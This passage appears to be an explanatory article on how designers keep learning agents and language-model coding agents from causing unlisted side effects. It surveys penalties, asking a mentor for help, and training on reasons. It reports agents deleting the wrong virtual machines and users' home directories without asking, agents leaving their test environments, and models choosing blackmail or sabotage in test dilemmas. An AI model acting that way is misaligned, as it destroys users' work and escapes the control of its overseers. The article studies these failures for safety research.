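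Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that one step avoided both problems. With this comparison, the program has to simulate what happens after the step, because a vase placed on the belt breaks only later.

The penalty also depends on the measure of difference from the baseline. A simple measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. It gives every irreversible change the same maximum penalty, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is the same as for breaking one. The researchers instead propose relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state.

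For example, a room with ten vases, each intact or broken, has 1,024 possible states if we ignore the robot's position. Breaking one vase makes half of them unreachable, so the loss is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, but breaking the tenth adds only 0.001. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but it gives a robot that has already broken several little incentive to avoid breaking the rest.

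Relative reachability with the step-by-step baseline worked well in all three main test environments. But the researchers chose the penalty weight β separately for each environment, using a hidden score for the behaviour they wanted. A designer who doesn't know which harm to expect has no such score.

The strongest objection is to using "doing nothing" as the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. Spilling coffee in the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for it. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that such an agent might decide that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define a suitable default for each task.

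### Side-effect penalties in SafeLife

The SafeLife researchers tried a simple version, with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. The table gives the results as percentages of the maximum possible.

| Task | λ | Task completed | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static level | 0 | 48% | 35% |
| | 1 | 42% | 21% |
| | 2 | 27% | 13% |
| Remove patterns, static level | 0 | 76% | 27% |
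| | 1 | 70% | 19% |
| | 2 | 53% | 10% |
| Build patterns, level with random growth | 0 | 48% | 27% |
| | 1 | 29% | 23% |
| | 1.5 | 3% | 7% |

On the static levels, a moderate penalty reduced damage with a modest loss of task performance. On levels with devices that produce new cells at random, the agent was also penalized for changes it hadn't caused. In the removal task, a penalty weight λ of 0.5 raised disruption of the randomly growing patterns from 9% to 91%, because the agent destroyed new growth to restore the starting state. In a navigation task, a λ of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 7% without reducing the damage.

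Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, got better results with attainable utility preservation. This method penalises an action if it changes how well the agent could pursue some other, arbitrary goal. Breaking equipment in a factory, for instance, makes many goals harder to achieve, including goals nobody has mentioned. With one such goal, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

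R(s, a) − λ × |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

where R is the task reward and Q estimates how much the agent could earn from the other goal after taking the action or after doing nothing. If breaking a pattern lowers that estimate from 5 to 2 and λ is 0.1, the agent loses 0.3.

The program first let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which became the reward for the arbitrary goal. It then learned Q over a million steps. Finally, it trained the agent on the combined reward for 3.9 million steps while raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

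Compared with PPO, which had no penalty, the agent caused 39% as much damage and earned 11% more reward in the hardest of the four tasks, which included random growth. In an easy building task, it caused 28% as much damage and also earned more reward. The reduction in damage was smaller in the other two tasks. The agent caused 63% as much damage as PPO in a building task with more green cells, where it earned less reward, and about three-quarters as much in a removal task.

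Surprisingly, one arbitrary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, so almost any goal can be used to detect the loss. They could not explain why four or eight goals worked worse than one. With a much larger λ, the agent stopped moving altogether. In the main comparison, the researchers tested agents on the same levels they had trained on, and agents trained on more levels tended to do more damage.

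A more basic limitation is that the penalty measures the agent's own options. A robot that breaks its tools loses options, but a robot that reads a private letter aloud may still be able to do everything it could before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may miss distant effects, and they warn developers against relying blindly on even a well-tested penalty.

Later work has changed parts of this design. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) uses SafeLife's own side-effect signal to train a separate safety agent that works across tasks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one the program adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees on the violation rate. It also lets the designer replace Q with another score of any kind. The chosen score and the definition of a violation then limit how useful the guarantee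 is.

### Asking a person in unfamiliar states

In all of these methods, the agent decides alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) argues that trial and error works only if no mistake is irreparable, and that an agent facing high stakes should be able to ask a supervisor for help. The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), points out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving very well afterwards.

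The agent in the follow-up compares its current state with the states it has already experienced. If it has experienced a similar one, it can use what it learned there. Otherwise it asks a mentor, who steers it away from harmful actions so that it never has to try them. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions from learning theory, such an agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help.

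The proof assumes "local generalization", which means knowledge transfers reliably between similar states and less reliably as they become less alike. Suppose copying the mentor's action from another state adds at most one percentage point of risk per unit of distance between the two states. An agent that accepts 0.1 percentage points of extra risk should ask the mentor whenever the nearest familiar state is more than a tenth of a unit away.

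An agent that asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states needs a suitable measure of how far a state is from those it knows. If a robot's sensor registers lava as the target, the robot would treat the lava as familiar and not ask. Disagreement between networks is another possible sign of unfamiliarity, but it predicted falls in CoinRun only under narrow conditions. The mentor must also know the right answer and reply in time.

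Language-model agents can ask questions in plain words, but they don't always learn when to ask. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) tested small models on instructions that could refer to more than one contact. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact the user meant. The paper concludes, in line with earlier work, that models need examples of good clarifying questions, not only of mistakes.

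*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent by comparing it with one that always hands the decision to a person. This avoids the problem of the winding road, because a person at the wheel would keep steering.

### Agents that work on computers

Language-model agents now edit files, run commands, send messages and make purchases. Their developers face the same problem as the designer of a platform game, but with far more possible outcomes.

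OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes training a coding agent to avoid data-destructive actions, meaning those that delete or corrupt data. It notes that harmless-sounding instructions such as "clean the folder" can involve dangerous commands. OpenAI had found that its coding models were more likely to attempt such actions when they came across changes made by the user. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent for leaving them alone.

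Overwriting the user's work is a well-defined label, because a program can check whether the user's edits are still there, but it is narrow. OpenAI reports a test of the GPT-5.6 models in which the agent has to complete a task without overwriting the user's work. The largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88. Both scored only 0.44 when they also had to complete the task correctly.

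OpenAI trains its models to ask for confirmation before risky actions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes messages, but 0.93 in a general category. This pattern is consistent with named risks being easier to learn than unnamed ones, though the tests may differ in difficulty.

OpenAI had another model review simulated coding work inside the company to find harms outside these categories. The reviewer assigned the second-highest severity level to behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This standard also covers behaviour that isn't among OpenAI's examples, which include deleting cloud data without approval and disabling monitoring. GPT-5.6 Sol reached this level more often than GPT-5.5, although the overall rate remained low.

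OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to the model being too eager to finish and assuming an action is allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden it. A reward function with a list of penalties is similar, because it doesn't penalise actions that aren't on the list. In one case, a user authorised an agent to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The agent couldn't find machines with the names it was given, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking. A rule against deleting virtual machines would also have blocked the user's request, so the "unsafe" label would have had to depend on which machines the user meant.

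The same command can also be harmless or disastrous depending on the value of one variable. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases while it had full access to their computers. The model tried to redirect a variable to a temporary directory but wiped the user's entire home directory instead. A label for "deletes the home directory" would identify the harm, but the agent would still have to predict that its command would delete the directory.

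*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of agents harming or exposing files. Overwriting accounted for 44%, deletion 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. These are shares of reported incidents, so they don't measure how often such incidents occur. The paper finds that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what a command will do to the files or undo the damage. Some damage is permanent. For example, a leaked password can't be made secret again.

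Harm that an agent does through accounts and networks never shows up in the files. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) tests agents against a list of unintended actions, including changing an application's settings, submitting a form, completing a purchase and messaging the wrong person. A user might also ask for any action on this list. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests what an agent does after causing harm. It has 50 scenarios, and human judges compare recovery attempts, since a fast recovery may not be the one a user would prefer.

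A formal definition of side effects reduces the problem of unlisted outcomes but doesn't remove it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having a side effect if it changes what is likely to happen to an outside system, compared with doing nothing, and the agent can't reverse the change freely and at once. This definition resembles the penalties of Krakovna and colleagues, but it applies only to systems that a contract names, such as databases, ledgers and security permissions, so someone still has to list those systems.

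*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that grant one another favours, some of which can damage the work of an absent team. A direct penalty for harmful favours cut the rate of harm in cases designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic feedback about downstream errors seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant the same favours.

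In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that agents had left their test environments. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) links the OpenAI incident to a more restrictive launch of the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, Astra triggered about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). OpenAI also found it significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office tasks.

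### Training on cases or on reasons

A developer who can't list every harm can train a model on many examples and hope that it generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their main tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer or sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases.

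The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This training, the closest equivalent to a long list of labelled states, reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, with extra instructions encouraging the assistant to discuss its ethics and values. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

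Training on about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of a very different kind of example worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of cases resembling the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, so the assistant never had to resist temptation itself. The model trained on this advice also did better on a separate automated audit of its behaviour. Training directly on cases like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so such training could hide a problem without solving it.

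The quality of the answers mattered as well as their subject. When the researchers skipped the step where Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate rose to 19%. The experiments used older models and mostly fictional dilemmas, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent that deletes the wrong files. Still, they suggest that adding more labelled cases is an inefficient way to cover unlisted ones.

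In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a related effect when they trained models on documents discussing the values the models should have, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. The same labels can therefore have different effects, depending on how the model interprets them.

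### When a short list is enough

Lists can still be useful. Krakovna and colleagues accept that explicit penalties can be enough for agents in a narrow set of environments, and that strict constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what to avoid. Kutasov and colleagues likewise consider direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a model's weakness to one particular trick for bypassing its safeguards.

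The robotic bicycle of Bokser and colleagues needed only a few hard limits, because its designers knew what would break the machine. Replacing those limits with a general penalty on change would have made the task harder, since the robot has to move fast and land hard. In the small platform level, the pit is the only hazard, so labeling it unsafe is enough.

A designer can sometimes make a broad task narrow by limiting what the agent can reach. By default, OpenAI's Codex agents run without network access and can edit files only in the current project. The agent can't damage websites or system files, so the developer doesn't have to list them. Users grant wider access for some tasks, because programs read settings stored elsewhere and installing software often changes shared directories. GPT-5.6 deleted home directories when users had given it full access and it was running without these limits.
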